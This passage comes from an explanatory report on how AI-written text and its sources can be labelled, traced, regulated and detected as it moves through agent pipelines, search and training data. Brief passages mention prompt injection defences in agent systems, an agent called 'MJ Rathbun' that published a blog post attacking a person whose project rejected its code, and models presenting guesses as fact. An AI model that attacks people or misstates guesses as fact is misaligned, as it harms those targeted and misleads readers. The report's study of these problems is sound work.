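| 50 | 99.5% |

With 20 sources, 88% of answers get the tag, although on average only two of the 20 sources are machine-written. An answer would get the same tag if all 20 were machine-written. If other models then use these answers as sources, an answer that draws on two of them gets the tag 98.5% of the time.

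The calculation assumes that the sources are independent, but search results often come in clusters. In the extreme case where a search returns either 20 machine-written pages or none, the probability stays at 10%. The calculation also assumes that someone labelled the machine-written pages, which nobody did for the page about the cement works.

Keeping the whole list of sources would be more informative than a single tag, because a reader could see that two out of 20 were machine-written. But a report based on five such answers could have 100 sources, about ten of them machine-written, and the list wouldn't show whether those ten supplied the main finding or nothing.

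### Keeping text away from the model

Software can keep the label smaller by not showing the model text it doesn't need. FIDES, the system that Costa and colleagues built, works like this:

1. When a tool returns data, the software labels each part of it.
2. If a part would add something to the label of the conversation, the software stores it and shows the main model only a name for it, such as "page_1".
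3. The main model can use the name in its next tool call, and the software inserts the stored text.
4. If the task requires someone to read the text, a separate model without any tools does so. The software stores its answer with the combined label of everything it read.
5. The main model can still open a stored text, but from then on the conversation has that text's label too.

Suppose an agent has to summarise the cement page and also write a note on timber prices. The main model wouldn't need to see the page, because it could have the separate model summarise "page_1". Only the summary would get the page's label.

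Agents complete fewer tasks with FIDES. Costa and colleagues tested it with GPT-4o on AgentDojo, a benchmark of office, travel, banking and messaging tasks. Averaged over the four areas, an ordinary agent without restrictions completed 84% of tasks. FIDES completed 61% even when it blocked nothing, because GPT-4o often mishandled the stored texts. In another test, the software also blocked risky actions based on untrusted data, to guard against instructions hidden in web pages and emails. FIDES then completed 50%, and an ordinary agent with labels completed 42%. GPT-4o is an old model, and OpenAI's o1 did better with FIDES. The 61% figure is more relevant here because a system that only recorded authorship would have no reason to block anything.

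Other designs take a similar approach. CaMeL, which *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* cites as an example, has a model write a plan and then runs the plan through an interpreter that enforces the rules. The design in *SPA* (2026) keeps labels on items that an agent stores for later jobs, so the note about scarce cement that B's agent saved would still have the web page's label when the agent used it for the garage advice. Under this design, a step also inherits the label of any data that determined whether it ran, an indirect influence that FIDES doesn't track.

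*FLOWSH* (Kim, Trampert and colleagues, 2026) applies labels to the command line, where an agent can read and change files with programs whose effects are hard to predict. The software monitors which files a command opens and which servers it contacts, combines their labels, and gives the result to every file the command changes. It stores the label with the file, so the label persists into the agent's next session. A developer can define any kind of label by supplying a rule for combining two labels and a fallback for unknown cases, so a team could use the system to track machine authorship.

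The labels would be coarse. The software gives one label to everything from the same server, so a human post and a machine-written post on one forum would get the same label. The software also counts a file as read if a command only opened it.

Kim and colleagues compared their system with a permissive sandbox that asks the user to approve any action it can't guarantee is safe. On office tasks, their system needed 5.8 times fewer approvals per completed task, but the agent's completion rate was 7.9 percentage points lower. On a benchmark of command-line tasks, it needed 22.5 times fewer approvals per completed task, and the completion rate was 9.7 percentage points lower.

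### Working out which inputs mattered

Another way to shrink the label is to find out which inputs the model used. *Sightline* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied model calls in open-source programs, where a program inserts data such as a user's question or a document into a prompt. It counted an input as used if the output copied or transformed its content, or if the content determined something such as a decision or a number. Between 12% and 14% of inputs were unused.

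If the same were true of search results, perfect tracing would leave about 17 of the 20 sources and lower the probability of a yes-or-no tag only from 88% to 83%. But programmers insert data they expect the model to need, whereas an agent may open 20 pages to find one fact. If the agent used only five of them, the probability would fall to 41%.

It is difficult to tell which inputs a model used. One test is to remove an input and see whether the original answer becomes less likely. This fails when two pages make the same claim, because the model can still get it from the other page. When Xu and colleagues added two copies of a piece of content, this method became little better than guessing for some models. Many web pages repeat each other, so this would be a common problem for an agent doing research.

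The method in *GIF* (2026) measures how strongly small changes to an input affect the output. Xu and colleagues show that this effect shrinks towards zero when the model gives its next word a probability close to 1. A model whose input includes "closed in 2019" will give the year a probability close to 1 when it restates the claim, so the measured effect is weak for the kind of fact a reader may want to trace.

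Xu and colleagues' own method, Sightline, uses attention, the mechanism through which a model draws on earlier tokens when it writes a new one. It runs the recorded prompt and answer through a model once and measures how strongly the answer's tokens attend to each input. Because a model can attend strongly to an input without using it, Xu and colleagues trained a classifier on examples that three AI judges had labelled. They set its threshold to miss about 1% of the inputs that the model had used.

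At that setting, Sightline removed 44% to 66% of the unnecessary labels, depending on the model, and took 0.12 to 0.20 seconds per call. It also works for models whose internals are secret, because an open model can read the same prompt and answer in their place with similar accuracy.

If each call has a 1% miss rate and the misses are independent, a label that belongs on the final text has about a 95% chance of surviving five calls. In a test with an AI agent, where Xu and colleagues allowed more misses, Sightline removed half of the unnecessary labels and missed 3.9% of the real ones. That miss rate might worry a bank that relies on labels to block payments, but most people who want to know where a report came from would accept it.

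Costa and colleagues mention a stricter alternative from earlier research. The software identifies the messages that seem to have influenced an answer, then has the model write the answer again using only those messages. The new answer needs only their labels, because the model wrote it without the others. This requires at least one more model call, and the new answer may differ from the old one.

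### Citations for individual claims

All these labels apply to a whole answer. A reader who wants to check one sentence needs a citation for that sentence. In the cement report, the claim about the closure should cite the web page, and the claim about the shortage should be marked as Model B's own inference. A combined label can't make this distinction because it lists the same sources for both.

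Citations are more precise but less reliable, because a model or program has to match each claim to a source. If the model that writes the text also writes the citations, it may cite the wrong page. If a separate program adds them afterwards, it will look for a page that agrees with the claim, which may not be the page the claim came from. For example, two pages might both say that the works closed in 2019, and the model might have read only one of them.

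| Method | What the label describes | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| Combined label | The whole answer | Lists sources the model didn't use |
| Tracing of used inputs | The whole answer | Sometimes omits a source the model did use |
| Citation | A single claim | Names a page that agrees with the claim but didn't supply it |

An accurate citation can also stop short of the original source. Wang and colleagues note that research on citations usually takes the source as given. If the report cites Model A's summary for the closure, a checker will find that the summary supports the claim but won't trace where Model A got it. Several citations may also lead back to one anonymous post, as in the test sets Jiao and colleagues built.

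Programs that track claims from one text to the next face a similar difficulty. Jamshidi and colleagues matched each claim with the most similar one in the next answer and treated it as deleted if none was similar enough. If a model reworded a claim heavily, this method could therefore record a deletion and a new claim, losing the link between the two versions.

Labels and citations work better together. The software has a record of which texts were in the model's context, so it can reject citations to any other text. If a claim has no citation, the software can fall back on the full list of those texts. Wang and colleagues propose something similar for run records, which can follow the W3C provenance standard. They record a "candidate" link when content may have passed from a source to a claim but nobody has established that the source supports the claim.

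Suppose Model B read 20 pages, cited the cement page for the closure and gave no source for the shortage. The record would show one confirmed citation for the closure and 20 candidate links for the shortage. If the person later learned that the cement works had never closed, they could find the closure claim immediately, but they would have to read B's reasoning to see that the shortage claim depended on it.

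## What the law requires to be marked, and what it exempts

Companies that build AI systems can mostly decide whether to keep run records or trace claims, but in the EU they have to mark what their models write. Article 50(2) of the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, applies to providers, meaning companies that put AI systems on the EU market under their own name. They must mark the audio, images, video and text their systems produce in a form that software can read, so that people can detect that AI generated or manipulated the content. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) interpret this duty, but they aren't binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

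The duty took effect on 2 August 2026. In July, the European Union had amended the Act to give providers of systems already on the market until 2 December to comply. That extension has just ended, so the duty now covers both old and new systems. But nobody has to mark text from before August, and older systems could lawfully produce unmarked text during the extension. If a model wrote the page about the cement works in October 2026, the page may have no mark even though the provider followed the law.

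Providers that break the rule risk a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of their worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (or, for small and medium-sized companies, whichever is lower). The amended Act makes the EU's AI Office responsible for most systems whose provider also developed the underlying model, while national authorities supervise most others. Suppose Model A is a summarising tool that a small company built on another company's model, and Model B is a chatbot whose provider also developed the underlying model. Two regulators would then supervise consecutive steps in producing the same report.

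### Two marks for files, one for loose text

The Act doesn't prescribe a technique, but six independent experts have written a voluntary code that providers can follow. Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues, in *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, ask for two layers of marking on most content: digitally signed metadata, such as a C2PA manifest, and a watermark. For text, the requirements depend on its format and length:

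| Output | Signed metadata | Watermark |
|---|---|---|
| PDF, Word or HTML file | Yes | Yes, unless the text is very short |
| Free-form text of about 200 tokens or more | No | Yes |
| Shorter free-form text | No | No |

Free-form text needs only a watermark because it can't carry metadata. The limit is 200 tokens because current watermarks need that much text for a basic level of reliability, and the drafters expect the limit to fall. Model A's summary of a single web page could easily be shorter than that, in which case the Code wouldn't require a mark even if the summary were a chat reply read by a person.

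The Code classes an HTML file as a file but the text shown on a website as free-form, so the marking required for the cement page depends on how the page was made. If the site's owner pasted in text from a chatbot, the chatbot's provider had only free-form text to mark. If an AI tool generated the whole HTML file, its provider should also have added signed metadata.

The Code encourages but does not require providers to add the names of the system and the company and the time of generation. They may also include the model's version. For content that AI has changed, the Code also encourages them to record the type of change. These details don't include the sources the model used or the instructions it received.

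According to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*, the Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have assessed the Code as adequate. Companies that don't sign it must demonstrate compliance another way and may face more requests for information. Signing doesn't prove compliance, though, because according to the July amendment such codes create no presumption of conformity.

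Signatories must also offer a way to detect their marks. For now, they may restrict detection of watermarks in free-form text to verified experts such as regulators, journalists and researchers, as Anthropic does. By 2 February 2027, they must make their watermark detectors work together. One option is to include a publicly readable signal in the content that identifies which company's detector to use. Model B's developer would then not have to try every detector, but would still need permission to use the right one.

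### Keeping the marks on a model's input

Measure 1.2 of the Code is the closest the EU rules come to governing the transfer of content from one AI system to another. When an AI system turns marked content into new output, its provider must make best efforts to keep the existing metadata marks and must not intentionally remove them. The duty applies as far as this is technically feasible and the marks follow open standards. Providers may still replace metadata in good faith where needed to keep it accurate.

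This measure is easy to apply when an AI tool replaces the background of a photograph, but harder when Model B reads a signed PDF of Model A's summary and writes its own conclusions. A's manifest would fail verification if it were copied onto the new text. Listing the PDF as an ingredient in a new manifest would preserve the information and seems the best way to satisfy the measure, although the Code doesn't mention ingredients. If B answers in a chat window, there is no file to hold the metadata, and B's provider could reasonably argue that keeping the metadata isn't feasible.

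The measure covers metadata but not watermarks, so B's provider doesn't have to check incoming text for A's watermark, preserve it or tell anyone about it. The Code asks A's provider to use marks that survive common changes, including paraphrasing and translation, as far as technically feasible. But A's watermark is unlikely to survive when B writes new text. A chat reply therefore has only one mark, a watermark, which the next provider doesn't have to preserve.

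### What falls outside the duty

The European Commission's guidelines exempt most of what passes between models. Point 68 excludes outputs intended only for other machines, such as messages between agents, "as long it is not perceived by natural persons". It also excludes source code, including comments that form an integral part of it. Point 63 excludes intermediate steps such as a model's reasoning, and actions such as web requests. If the EU rules had applied to the "MJ Rathbun" agent, its blog post attacking Shambaugh would have needed a mark, but its rejected code would not.

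The Commission's reason is that Article 50(2) is meant to help people distinguish AI-generated content from other content, so that they are harder to deceive or manipulate. Content that no person is supposed to interpret, verify or act on doesn't affect that purpose. The guidelines also list organisations that should benefit from the marks, including regulators, researchers, search engines and rightsholders, but the list doesn't mention AI systems that read other systems' output.

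This reasoning works for a message that has no further effect on anyone, but it is weaker for a chain that ends with a human reader. The person who receives the cement report can see from its mark that AI wrote it, but not that the closure claim went through two other models first. One of those models may have presented a guess as fact, as some did in *LaunderBench*.

Point 73 adds that providers don't have to keep a full provenance chain. They may use such records to comply, but a mark that identifies the output as AI-generated is enough. The Act separately requires high-risk AI systems, such as some used in hiring, to log events automatically. The July amendment postponed this requirement to December 2027 at the earliest, and it wouldn't normally apply to software that writes trade reports.

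Article 50(2) also has an exception for systems that only help with standard editing or don't substantially change their input. The guidelines place grammar correction and translation in this category. Summaries need a mark, and so does rewriting that changes a text's style, structure and meaning. The line roughly follows content authorship, since a person who has their own report translated still supplied everything in it. (Claude's watermark appears on translations anyway, so Anthropic marks more than the guidelines require.)

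The translation exception seems to create a gap when the original is machine-written. Suppose Model C writes the cement report in English, and another company's system translates it into Portuguese. The translation replaces every word, which would normally destroy C's watermark, and the guidelines don't require the second company to add its own. Measure 1.2 would protect metadata on a file but not a watermark in pasted text. The guidelines don't discuss this case, so a regulator might take a stricter view.

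### The rules at each step of the cement report

The table assumes that every provider follows the Code, that the duty already applied when the models wrote the texts, and that each text is long enough to need a watermark.

| Text | Who reads it | Marks the AI provider has to add |
|---|---|---|
| Web page | The public and Model A | A watermark, if the owner pasted in free-form text |
| A's summary | Only Model B | None |
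| B's reasoning | Nobody | None |
| B's conclusions | Only Model C | None |
| C's report | The person | Signed metadata and a watermark in a PDF, or a watermark in a chat reply |
| Published report | The public | None beyond those C's provider has already added |
| Training copy | A crawler | None |

A narrow exemption also covers output that companies use internally. The output must be strictly technical, only a limited group of people inside the organisations involved may see it, and the company must not intend to share it outside them. A report for publication fails at least the last condition.

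Under Article 50(4), anyone who uses AI professionally to produce text that informs the public on a matter of public interest also has to tell readers, with a visible label, that AI produced it. These matters include economic developments that may be open to public debate under the guidelines, so a page about a factory closure would probably qualify. Since nobody checked the page, its owner should have labelled it if they ran the site professionally.

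The person who published the report could avoid the label by having someone review the text and by taking editorial responsibility for it. Putting their name at the top isn't enough. The reviewer needs relevant knowledge and must at least check the facts, and any substantive change by an AI after sign-off cancels the exemption. A proper review might well have found that the closure claim had no reliable source.

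Later readers can't tell from a missing label whether a person wrote the text, someone reviewed it, or the publisher ignored the rule. Freshfields' *EU AI Act Unpacked #33* (2026), a law firm's comparison of the Code's drafts, notes that publishers don't have to record each review. The first draft would have made them distinguish "fully AI-generated" from "AI-assisted" content. The final version dropped this requirement but offers optional icons for generated and modified content.

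### When an exempt message reaches a person or a training set

Suppose the person opens the software's log to find out why the report mentions a cement shortage, and reads A's summary there. Under point 68, messages between machines are exempt only as long as no person perceives them. The guidelines don't specify what should happen once someone does, or whether an engineer looking through a log counts as perceiving them.

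On the most natural reading, the summary loses its exemption when the software displays it to the person. By then, A's provider may be unable to add a watermark, because methods like SynthID-Text work while the model is generating text. The provider could watermark everything from the start, or the software could attach a notice whenever it displays a stored message. Under the guidelines, if a provider can't tell in advance whether an agent will deal with a person, the agent should identify itself whenever such contact is reasonably likely. Applying the same principle to stored messages would make sense, but that is an inference from a different part of Article 50.

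Read literally, the exemption would still apply to messages used as training data, because a model can learn from them without anyone reading them. The guidelines don't mention this case either. Measure 1.2 doesn't seem to help, because it covers content that a system takes as input and transforms into an output, which describes using a model rather than training one. A company could therefore train a new model on years of its agents' messages without having had to mark any of them.

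Public web pages generated by AI should at least start out with marks, but Article 50(2) doesn't make a crawler's operator responsible for marking pages that other people's systems generated. The guidelines encourage those who distribute content to preserve marks but don't require it.

### Agents that have to identify themselves

Article 50(1), which covers AI systems that interact directly with people, comes closer than the marking rule to addressing action authorship. According to the European Commission's guidelines, an agent must disclose that it is artificial and whom it is acting for. In the "MJ Rathbun" case, these disclosures would have given Shambaugh the two facts he most needed about the account that attacked him.

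The disclosure is for the person dealing with the agent, and nothing requires it to stay with the text. Background calls between AI systems are exempt if their output isn't intended to reach people, so such a call from Model B to Model C doesn't have to identify whom Model B is working for.

Under the guidelines, agents should also identify themselves to their users at key steps such as authorisation and reporting, including when they rely on output from other AI systems. It isn't clear whether they must also disclose which material came from those systems. If so, Model C would have to tell the person that its report is based on text by A and B, which would be more useful than any of the required marks.

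### China and California

China's labelling rules and the accompanying national standard, GB 45438-2025, took effect on 1 September 2025. They require visible labels on many kinds of AI-generated content, including text, and a hidden label in file metadata. The hidden label has fields for the company that produced the content and the platform that distributed it, each with a reference number. Online platforms must check the metadata and add their own details.

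The Chinese label also shows how strong the evidence is. It classes content as AI-generated based on its metadata, possibly AI-generated if the user declared it, or suspected if the platform found signs of AI. A model or crawler could make better use of these grades than of a yes or no. But the label names only one producer and one distributor. For the published cement report, it would name Model C's provider and the platform that carried the report, with no field for Models A and B.

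California's AI Transparency Act requires large providers to put hidden disclosures in images, video and audio. These include the provider's name, the system's name and version, the time and a unique identifier. This is more than the EU requires, but the Act doesn't cover text, so it wouldn't apply to anything in the cement example. AB 853, an amendment signed in October 2025, moved the start date to 2 August 2026, the same day as the EU's.

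AB 853 regulates what happens after publication more strictly than the EU rules do. From 1 January 2027, it requires large online platforms to show users the provenance data attached to content, and bars them from knowingly stripping that data when keeping it is technically feasible. A similar EU rule for text would protect the metadata on the published report.

### The privacy objection

WITNESS, a human rights organisation that helps people document abuses on video, set out the main objection to richer records in its 2019 report *Ticks or It Didn't Happen*. A record that establishes where footage came from can also lead the authorities to the person who filmed it. If audiences come to expect such records, they may stop believing people who can't safely provide one. The same applies to text. An activist who has a chatbot translate a statement could be in danger if the file stores the original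 prompt or an account name.

The usual reply is that a mark can identify the machine without identifying its user. Under point 94 of the European Commission's guidelines, marks should indicate how the content came about, not who created it, and providers shouldn't process information about the creator for this purpose. Bontcheva and colleagues tell signatories to leave privacy-sensitive information out of their provenance metadata, and recommend storing it separately if a user asks to include it. California's law similarly bars providers' detection tools from revealing personal provenance data.

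China's labeling rules tie content more closely to the user. A provider may supply content without a visible label if the user asks for it, but must then keep logs about the recipient for at least six months. Even California's unique identifier could identify a user if the provider stores it with account records.

The reply works for wording authorship, because the name of a widely used model reveals almost nothing about who was using it, but it fails for action authorship, because a record of who gave an instruction has to identify that person in some way. A company can limit the risk by keeping this information in a run record that only an auditor may open. But the Code's optional logging covers only a system's outputs, and the drafters state that it creates no general commitment to keep prompts. The marking rules therefore don't guarantee that an auditor will have a record of what the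 person asked Model B to do.

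## How machine-written text re-enters search results and training data

Suppose the person puts the cement report on their company's website, both as a signed PDF and as an ordinary web page. Over the following months, a search engine fetches the web page and stores its text so that AI search tools can use it. Common Crawl, a nonprofit that archives public web pages about once a month, also fetches the page. A developer later uses the archive to train a new model.

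### What survives the crawl

Common Crawl provides one file with a page's full HTML and another with only the body text, according to Pew Research Center's *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*. Developers who start from the HTML usually run their own extraction program, which keeps the main text and discards menus, footers and code. They then deduplicate the collection by deleting pages that are the same or nearly the same as another.

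| Record on the report's page | Saved HTML | Extracted text | After deduplication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed manifest in the page's code | Yes | No | No |
| AI notice in the footer | Yes | Often not | Often not |
| AI notice in the first paragraph | Yes | Yes | If the surviving copy has it |
| Web address and crawl date | Stored with the page | If the developer keeps them | For the surviving copy |
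| Model C's watermark | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The person's run record | No | No | No |

Text extraction removes the most information about authorship. A developer could read the manifest before extracting the text and store the result in a separate field, but many pages contain little metadata. Only 10% to 15% of the pages in Pew's samples had even a publication date in their code. The watermark survives extraction because it is in the words, but the developer can't use it without access to the provider's detector.

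Deduplication can remove a label by accident. If a trade newspaper reprints the report without its AI notice, the program may keep the newspaper's copy and delete the labelled one. A careful developer would combine the records of both copies before deleting either. Deduplication programs compare wording, so if ten other models restate the closure claim in new words, all ten pages stay in the collection and look like independent sources.

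An AI search tool may index the whole page but pass only a few sentences to its model. That is too little text for current watermarks, and the AI notice may be elsewhere on the page. If someone asks the tool whether cement is scarce in the region, it could find both the original page and the report and cite them as two sources for one claim.

### What dataset documentation covers

*Datasheets for Datasets* (Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues, 2021), an influential proposal for documenting training data, includes questions about who collected the data, how they acquired each item and whether they used a model to derive any of it. A developer could mention machine-written text in the answers, but no question is specifically about how much the dataset contains.

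In the EU, providers of general-purpose AI models have to publish a summary of their training data. The European Commission's 2025 template has a synthetic data section where providers state whether they used AI to generate training data and, if so, which models. For web pages, providers list their crawlers, the collection period and the largest domains, but they don't have to estimate how much of the crawled text was machine-written. The cement report would therefore count as crawled data, though the same text would count as synthetic data if the provider had generated it.

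### How much of the web is machine-written

Because so few labels are available, researchers have to use style detectors to estimate the machine-written share. The largest estimate comes from *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026), which sampled 5.1 million pages from 71 Common Crawl archives and estimates that AI had written or edited text on about 24% of pages in August 2026. The share grew by 4.6 percentage points a year from early 2023 to early 2025, and by 8.1 points a year after that.

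The researchers ran every page through Open Pangram, a detector trained on labelled examples, and every page with English text through Binoculars, which measures how predictable the words are to a pair of language models. They measured the detectors' false alarm rates on pages archived before 2022, when the web contained almost no AI text. They had set Open Pangram to flag 1% of the human texts in a benchmark, but it flagged 4.5% of the pre-2022 pages in English only and 28.5% of those that mixed English with another language. The errors clustered on particular sites, which suggests that the detector was reacting to page templates.

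A simple formula shows how researchers can correct for such errors. If a detector catches a share s of machine-written pages and wrongly flags a share f of human ones, then:

True share = (flagged share − f) / (s − f)

Visokay and colleagues use a more elaborate model that lets the error rates vary with a page's language, length and type of site. Their interval for the total, 22.9% to 24.4%, accounts for uncertainty in those rates.

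Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026) used the same Open Pangram detector for the Pew study but got a much lower figure. They sampled 490,000 English-language pages and found signs of AI writing on 10% of those from July 2026. Visokay and colleagues estimated 32.8% for English-only pages in August. Pew didn't correct for detector errors, but this explains little of the gap. In Pew's study, the detector flagged about 1% of pages from before ChatGPT. If it caught 72.5% of machine-written pages, the rate Visokay and colleagues measured for fully machine-written English text, the corrected share would be only about 13%.

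The rest of the difference probably comes from how the teams prepared the pages. Visokay and colleagues excluded pages with fewer than 500 characters of main text and removed menus and other clutter before running the detector. Pew used Common Crawl's plain-text files and a different threshold. Neither figure is obviously wrong, so a developer planning a filter should allow for a tenth to a third of English pages.

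Estimates are higher for new pages, because much of the web is older than ChatGPT. Among pages in Pew's July 2026 sample with a publication date after ChatGPT's release, 35% showed signs of AI writing. These pages may not be typical, since most pages have no date. Pew notes that Dolezal and colleagues also found 35% for newly published websites, using data from the Internet Archive.

The marketing firm Graphite found an even larger share among articles. According to Axios' *AI writing hasn't overwhelmed the web yet* (2025), Graphite ran a detector called Surfer on 65,000 web addresses from 2020 to 2025. AI-generated articles briefly outnumbered human ones in November 2024, and the two then stayed roughly equal. In Graphite's own tests, Surfer wrongly flagged 4.2% of human articles and missed 0.6% of AI articles. The miss rate is probably higher on the web, because Graphite generated the AI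 test articles with only one model, GPT-4o.

Machine-written text is most common on sites that few others link to. Visokay and colleagues estimate its share at 27.5% on the least-linked sites, which include small businesses and local organisations, and 11.6% on the most-linked ones. The share is 29.5% for .com addresses and about 6% for .gov and .edu. A developer could reduce the machine-written text in a corpus by keeping only prominent sites, but this would also remove most of the web's local knowledge, including, in this sample, the pages of a Swedish rabbit breeder and a French roofing contractor.

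### What AI search tools cite

AI search tools also cite machine-written text. In *Synthetic Sources?*, Allaham and Diakopoulos (2026) asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity 712 questions about politics, health and the environment. A commercial version of Pangram classed about 16% of the unique sources the tools cited as AI-generated, and the share was highest for environmental questions.

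False alarms probably account for little of the 16%. When Visokay and colleagues tested the commercial Pangram 4, it wrongly flagged only 2 of 20,100 pages from before 2022. Their figures also imply that it missed about 13% of the machine-written texts in RAID, a benchmark of text mostly from 2023-era models. If the version that Allaham and Diakopoulos used behaves similarly, 16% is more likely to be too low than too high. But it is a share of sources, and doesn't show how many answers relied on a machine-written source or whether the cited pages were wrong.

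Graphite reported similar figures, classing 14% of articles in Google's search results and 18% of those cited by chatbots as AI-generated. Both shares are well below the share among new articles. Search engines therefore seem to filter out some machine-written text, perhaps because they favour established sites.

Search ranking may not fully explain which sources an AI tool cites. *User First Intelligence* (2026) summarises an audit by Kakimov and colleagues of AI Overviews, the AI answers Google shows above its search results. On questions about topics such as health and money, AI Overviews cited AI-generated documents more often than human ones, even after the researchers accounted for ranking. Another audit in the same summary found that nearly 30% of the domains cited in AI Overviews didn't appear on the first page of ordinary results. Readers are unlikely to catch a weak source, because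 they clicked a link inside an AI summary in only 1% of visits to pages with a summary.

### How much a filter leaves behind

Suppose a developer has 1,000 pages, of which 300 are machine-written, and wants to remove them. If half of the machine-written pages still have accurate labels, the developer can delete those 150. The other 150 remain among 700 human-written pages, so the machine-written share falls from 30% to about 18%.

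For a detector, the calculation also has to include the human pages it deletes by mistake. If p is the machine-written share at the start, s the share of machine-written pages the detector catches, and f the share of human pages it wrongly removes, then:

Share left = p(1 − s) / [p(1 − s) + (1 − p)(1 − f)]

| Filter | Machine-written pages left | Human pages left | Machine-written share |
|---|---|---|---|
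| None | 300 | 700 | 30% |
| Labels on half the machine-written pages | 150 | 700 | 18% |
| Detector: catches 95%, wrongly removes 1% | 15 | 693 | 2% |
| Detector: catches 72.5%, wrongly removes 4.5% | 83 | 669 | 11% |
| Labels, then the weaker detector | 41 | 669 | 6% |

The weaker detector has the error rates that Visokay and colleagues measured for Open Pangram on English text. Labels still help when used with it, because they halve the number of machine-written pages it misses without removing any human-written ones. But the last row is accurate only if the detector works equally well on labelled and unlabelled pages. Editing can remove a label and also make the text harder to detect, so the true result would probably be worse.

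Machine-written text is harder to detect in languages other than English. Open Pangram caught only 36.3% of machine-written texts in a multilingual benchmark. At that rate, a 1,000-page corpus that was 30% machine-written would still be 22% machine-written after filtering, even if the detector wrongly removed just 1% of the human pages. If the pages mixed English with another language, where its false-alarm rate is 28.5%, the detector would wrongly remove about 200 of the 700 human pages.

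A detector such as Open Pangram learns from examples of particular models' writing, so its accuracy on those examples is a poor guide to its accuracy on newer models, which may write differently. When Visokay and colleagues excluded test texts from the same source as Open Pangram's training data, its detection rate fell from 89.9% to 72.5%. Much of the remaining test data came from 2023-era models, so the rate for a newly released model could be quite different.

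Edited text is harder to detect because it mixes two writers' habits. On 258 essays and scientific texts that people had written with current models, Open Pangram flagged 94.2% and Binoculars only 34.1%. Human wording makes a passage less predictable, which weakens the pattern Binoculars relies on. There is also no obvious point at which an edited page becomes machine-written. Pew counted a page as machine-written if it scored at least 0.2 on a scale from 0 (fully human) to 1 (fully AI). A higher threshold would leave more human pages unflagged, but also more lightly edited ones.

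Running several detectors helps less when they miss the same machine-written texts. Visokay and colleagues found that Open Pangram and Binoculars tended to do this, although their mistakes on human pages were independent. Two detectors from one developer can also disagree. Pew found that Open Pangram and the commercial Pangram 3.3 agreed on 96% of pages, but they would have agreed on about 90% by chance because most pages are clearly human. Detectors are therefore better suited to estimating the share of pages that are machine-written than to judging individual pages.

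### Testing a whole corpus

A developer may want to know only whether a batch of documents is worth using. Myakala, Namburi and colleagues (2026), in *SynthSentry*, propose a test that scores the whole batch and needs no labels. It uses three statistics:

1. Lexical diversity, which is the number of different words relative to the length of the text. It tends to fall in machine-written text.
2. The frequency of rare word sequences, which models tend to underuse.
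3. Disagreement between three small language models about how predictable each document is. They tend to disagree less about machine-written text.

The developer first computes the same statistics for text from before the spread of generative AI. The score is the distance between the new batch and that reference text:

s = √[(f − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f − μ)]

Here f contains the batch's three statistics, μ contains their averages in the reference text, and Σ describes how much they vary and how strongly they move together. Dividing by Σ prevents the score from counting the same change twice when two statistics move together.

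The evidence for SynthSentry is very thin. Myakala and colleagues made 36 test batches of 20 documents each from a handful of hand-written sentences and repetitive templates. SynthSentry's score ranked the batches by their machine-like share with a correlation of 0.930, but lexical diversity alone did better, at 0.969. They note that a diversity measure easily detects repetitive templates and that fluent AI text would be harder to detect. A separate test with text from small language models used only 12 human and 12 generated documents per class, too few to show whether the method works on unfamiliar models.

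SynthSentry's most useful result concerns false alarms on legal and clinical documents, which are repetitive even when people write them. With a simple threshold meant to flag 5% of human text, SynthSentry flagged 21% of the legal and clinical samples labeled as human. Setting the threshold with a separate set of 100 documents from the same field reduced this to 4.4%. However, most of these samples also came from templates.

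Running the three models on an ordinary processor would take 3,674 to 7,047 hours per billion tokens, too slow for a large crawl, and Myakala and colleagues had no graphics processors to test a faster version. Deleting suspicious text can also remove useful documents. When the researchers removed 75% of a small corpus in which they had planted facts, a model trained on the rest recalled fewer of those facts, because the filter had started to delete the documents that contained them.

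### Radioactive watermarks

If a developer doesn't filter out watermarked text, the model it trains may pick up a faint version of the watermark. A watermark with this effect is called radioactive. Sander, Fernandez and colleagues (2024), in *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive*, showed how to test for it. In their main experiments, a secret key and the two preceding tokens select a quarter of the vocabulary as "green", and the provider's software makes green tokens more likely. To test someone else's model, the provider proceeds as follows:

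1. It feeds watermarked text into the suspect model and records which token the model predicts at each position.
2. It uses the key to check whether each predicted token is green.
3. It counts each combination of preceding tokens and prediction only once. It also skips any pair of preceding tokens that appeared earlier in the input, because the model might simply be copying what followed.
4. It calculates how likely the number of green tokens would be if the model had never trained on the watermarked text.

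A model without such training should pick green tokens a quarter of the time. The experiments used 225,000 predictions, so the expected count is 56,250, with a standard deviation of about 205. About 880 extra green tokens, which would raise the share from 25% to 25.4%, would be enough to bring the probability of a chance result below 1 in 100,000. A bias this small would be undetectable in a single answer, but it can be detected over hundreds of thousands of tokens.

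The researchers had Llama 2 write 100,000 pairs of instructions and answers, with and without a watermark, and fine-tuned the older Llama 1 on different mixtures of the two. When 5% of the training text was watermarked, the test detected the watermark at the 1-in-100,000 significance level, even though the provider didn't know which texts had been used for training. This required access to the model's internal probabilities. With only the model's written answers, at least 10% of the training text had to be watermarked. Skipping repeated tokens was essential, because without this step the test on written answers gave overwhelming false evidence against models that had not been trained on watermarked text.

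Watermarks in commercial use may leave weaker traces. The key in these experiments used two preceding tokens, while SynthID-Text normally uses four. Longer sequences repeat less often, so a model has fewer chances to learn the pattern. In a smaller test on a model trained entirely on marked text, the probability of getting a result at least as strong by chance was about 1 in 16 billion with two tokens and about 1 in 25 with four.

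In 2026, Sander and colleagues tested their newer watermark, TextSeal, on distillation, in which a developer trains a smaller student model on a larger teacher model's output. A 14-billion-parameter teacher worked through 5,000 mathematics problems, and a 3-billion-parameter student trained on the roughly 2,000 to 2,400 solutions that passed quality checks. The researchers made separate sets of solutions with TextSeal, SynthID-Text and an older watermark, all using three preceding tokens. They then fed the solutions back to the student and scored 1.4 to 2.2 million of its predictions.

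All three watermarks left clear traces. For TextSeal, the probability of getting such a result by chance was about 4 in 10¹¹⁰. The student's accuracy on school mathematics problems rose from 64.5% to 79.9%, and the watermark made no significant difference to what the student learned. But all the training solutions had the watermark, and the testers had the exact solutions and full access to the student. A company that suspects a rival of copying its model would often have neither.

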